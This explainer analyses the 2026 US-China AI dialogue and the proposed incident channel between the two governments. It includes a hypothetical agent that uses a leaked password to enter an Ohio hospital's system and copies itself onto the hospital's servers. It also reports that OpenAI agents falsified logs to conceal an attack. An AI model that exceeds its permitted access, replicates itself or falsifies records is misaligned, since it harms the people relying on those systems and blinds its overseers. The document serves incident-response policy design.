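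Trump returned to the subject on his state visit to Beijing in May 2026. Later that month a commentary from Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". American specialists were more cautious about the channels announced during the visit, judging by DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

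On 20 September Vice Premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York. They discussed AI as well as trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026) and named He and Bessent as the lead officials.

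The advantage of this arrangement is that the trade teams were already on their eighth round of talks and their leaders have direct access to Trump and Xi. But a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt the AI talks too, and officials who negotiate both issues together may be tempted to exchange safety promises for chips. Neither He nor Bessent is a technical expert, so the quality of the talks will depend on whom they bring.

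### The two texts of September 2026

After Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The American wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the foreign ministry.

| | White House | Chinese government |
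|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | In November |
| Direct line | Bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | Bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The two texts are almost identical except in what they call AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound "fake". The Chinese government kept writing "AI". Reuters reported in September that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the new term, but that statement did not commit Beijing to adopting it.

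The difference could matter when officials write rules for the channel, because an AI agent can cause an accident without being superintelligent in researchers' usual sense. The Trump administration uses "SI" for the whole technology, so it presumably doesn't mean to exclude such accidents. Officials could avoid the argument by defining which events to report without using either name.

Trump also made clear that he was offering little. The day after Xi's visit ended, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

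### What happened in November

Bessent described the plans for the dialogue in a speech at a dinner in New York on 10 November. He said the two countries would go on competing but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that he wanted the two sides to exchange testing methods and each to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke at the dinner and asked both countries to put cooperation first, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

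Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks. At the Asia-Pacific summit there, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements". The two leaders differ more on global rules than on the incident channel, since a direct line between two governments imposes no regulation.

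#### Did they agree on "minimum guardrails"?

*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported an agreement based on an interview in which Trump told NBC, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails." He added that "we didn't get into the definition". Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention guardrails.

Trump described an opinion that he and Xi shared, but no official text turns it into a commitment, and without a definition neither country could break it. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump also said both leaders want regulations, but he didn't say which ones.

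Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks, and the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but not armed forces.

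It is also unclear what the promise would require. A commander might approve an operation in the morning and let software choose 200 targets during the day. Centrum.cz asks whether that approval would be enough or whether a person would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

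#### Did the November round take place?

There was no public confirmation by 4 December that the meeting had taken place. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that both sides had settled on 27 November and were preparing the round through the trade consultations. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month, which suggests that the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen didn't count as a round. Officials may have met quietly on the 27th, or the meeting may have been delayed after the chip rule. A short delay would mean little, but if months pass without a round, the agreement to talk regularly will look doubtful.

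Military talks between the two countries have been steadier. Defence officials held a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The Shanghai meeting began two days after the new chip rule, so technical talks can survive such a dispute. Even so, a military memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing revealed after the September summit, was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed about it. The AI channel has less experience to draw on, and agreements there could easily take longer.

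### One accident, step by step

The September texts contain only a promise of a channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, compares it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War but notes that nobody has said which incidents would justify using it. To be useful, the channel needs a definition of an incident, a requirement that companies report incidents to their own government, a threshold for telling the other government, trained staff at both ends, and protection for the secrets the two sides exchange.

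Suppose a company in Hangzhou runs an agent that compares prices of medical equipment. The agent finds a leaked password, enters the purchasing system of a hospital in Ohio, and starts copies of itself on the hospital's servers to finish sooner. Two days later the copies overload the network and doctors can't open patient records, though nobody in China ordered an attack. This example is invented, but Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there.

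#### Is it an incident?

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would probably trigger an alert. By that standard, the Ohio case becomes an incident as soon as the agent uses the password. Chan expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, and gives a hospital forced to shut down as one example. Under his standard, there may be nothing to report until the records become unavailable.

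Triolo's trigger gives the hospital two days' warning, but it would also catch many harmless intrusions. Chan's would produce fewer alerts, most of them too late to prevent the damage.

#### Does the company know, and does it tell its government?

Triolo says both governments would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home. Existing laws only partly require this. Companies also can't report incidents they haven't noticed. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, but OpenAI didn't find out until the 20th that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's August technical report. The agents had also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, the records of what a system has done.

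The Hangzhou company might notice and still keep quiet, because it could lose its American customers or end up on a US trade blacklist. A legal duty to report would help, but the company would be more willing to obey if Washington promised not to punish it for an accident it reported promptly and helped to stop.

#### When does Beijing warn Washington?

A clock shows how much depends on this step. All times are in Ohio, and the delays are invented.

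| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, 6 a.m. | The agent enters the hospital's system |
| Tuesday, noon | The company notices |
| Tuesday, 4 p.m. | The company tells the Chinese authorities |
| Wednesday, 8 a.m. | Doctors lose access to patient records |
| Wednesday, 4 p.m. | The authorities finish checking the report and warn Washington |

Everyone here acts fairly quickly, but the warning still arrives eight hours too late. If Beijing had passed on the company's report within two hours, without checking it first, the hospital would have had 14 hours to disconnect the server. The two governments should therefore allow provisional warnings that either of them can later correct. Otherwise a cautious official will always have a reason to wait for one more fact, particularly if the first report is embarrassing.

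#### Who answers?

Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, told AFP that one of the real questions is "who sits at each end". Scott Bessent and He Lifeng can't staff the channel themselves. It needs people on duty at night who can read a technical report in either English or Chinese and know whom to call about an incident at, for example, a hospital in Ohio.

Triolo suggests that technical staff could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies, but neither choice is straightforward. CAISI's experts test models and may have no authority over a hospital's computers. CnAISDA had no dedicated staff in October 2025, and the Chinese regulators who receive incident reports work elsewhere. A warning could easily reach someone who understands it but can't act on it, or the reverse. The two governments could find such gaps with little effort by sending each other practice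 alerts.

#### Will Washington believe it?

By Wednesday the Americans may have traced the intrusion to a Chinese company. They have reasons to suspect an attack, and Bessent said in November that people were already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. If Beijing says the intrusion was an accident, it will have to provide evidence.

The company's logs would be the natural evidence, because they could show what the customer asked for and what the agent did. But complete logs might contain private data, details of unpatched software flaws, and reasoning that a competitor could use to train its own model. The Americans would also have secrets to protect, including how they traced the agent. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information.

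The first message can leave most of this out. The hospital needs to know which password the agent used, which computers it contacted, when it entered, and whether the company has stopped it. Those details would help the hospital remove the copies without revealing how the model works.

A government could also pretend that a deliberate attack was an accident, but it would then have to help the victim end the attack or be caught refusing. That would discourage a government from lying if it wanted to cause damage. It would do less to discourage spies, who could copy the hospital's data and then report a runaway agent. American officials would still need to investigate for themselves, but they would have less reason to retaliate in the meantime.

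#### If the agent is American, or nobody knows whose it is

The steps are the same if an American company's agent enters the computer systems of a hospital in Chengdu. Chinese officials might hear from the hospital before US officials hear from the company, and would then need to use the channel to ask about the agent. Bessent has described the channel as a way for a country to give warnings about its own models, but asking about a foreign model may be just as important. The rules should set a deadline for the other side to reply, even if only to say that it is still investigating.

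Open weights cause a harder problem, because the developer and Beijing may both be unaware of an agent that someone in a third country runs privately on a Chinese model. Chinese officials would then have to say they don't know, and US officials couldn't tell from that answer whether it was true. The channel could still carry technical advice about how the model behaves, but it couldn't settle who was responsible.

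### Liu Chong's shared terms and response levels

The Chinese researcher Liu Chong has proposed that the US and China agree on common terms for AI risks and on levels of response. Agreed levels would make it easier to choose between Triolo's early trigger and Chan's later one, because not every alert would have to reach a minister.

The table illustrates how such levels might work; it is not Liu's own scale. Its examples draw on Triolo and Chan, and on Melanie Sisson of Brookings, who told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

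| Level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent enters a hospital's purchasing system but does no damage | Duty staff exchange technical details |
| 2 | The hospital loses access to patient records | Senior officials speak within hours, and the company confirms that it has stopped the agent |
| 3 | An agent reaches a nuclear command system | The two leaders speak at once |

The Ohio case would begin at level 1 on Monday and move to level 2 on Wednesday. By then, the duty staff on both sides should know each other's names and have the basic facts.

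Shared terms would prevent some simple mistakes. If Chinese officials reported "loss of control", Americans might imagine a system copying itself across the internet when a company had only lost contact with one agent for an hour. The terms would have to describe things people can observe, such as whether the agent still responds to a stop command.

Even with severity levels, the government of the country whose company caused an accident would be tempted to rate it too low. The victim's government would know more about the harm, so the simplest remedy is to let it raise the level by itself. It might sometimes exaggerate, but an unnecessary phone call between senior officials would do little damage.

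### The part developers have and the part they would need

The published terms give developers no role in the channel, although in most accidents only they could stop the agent. A Chinese developer can currently report to its regulators and publish what it chooses, and an American developer can do much the same. The new arrangement gives neither an agreed way to reach the other country's government, or even the hospital.

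Developers would first need a contact who is available at any hour and has the authority to shut down an agent without waiting for the sales department. They would also need to keep logs where the agent can't alter them, a precaution that July's attack showed matters in practice. Each agent would need an identity that a victim can trace to its operator, so Americans would need a way to look up China's agent identity codes.

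The company could often act faster by calling the hospital directly and telling both governments at the same time. Beijing might dislike a Chinese company giving a foreign institution details of a security failure, so the agreement should explicitly allow the company to share the few facts needed to stop the damage.

All this concerns what happens after an agent has gone wrong. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. For agents, that could include showing that the stop command works and that the agent stays out of networks it has no permission to enter. The two governments could start by comparing how they test for this. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests an even more modest start, with each side explaining which risks it sees and what it can do about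 them at home. He calls this the "low-hanging fruit", and it is the part of the dialogue that requires no new law or institution.
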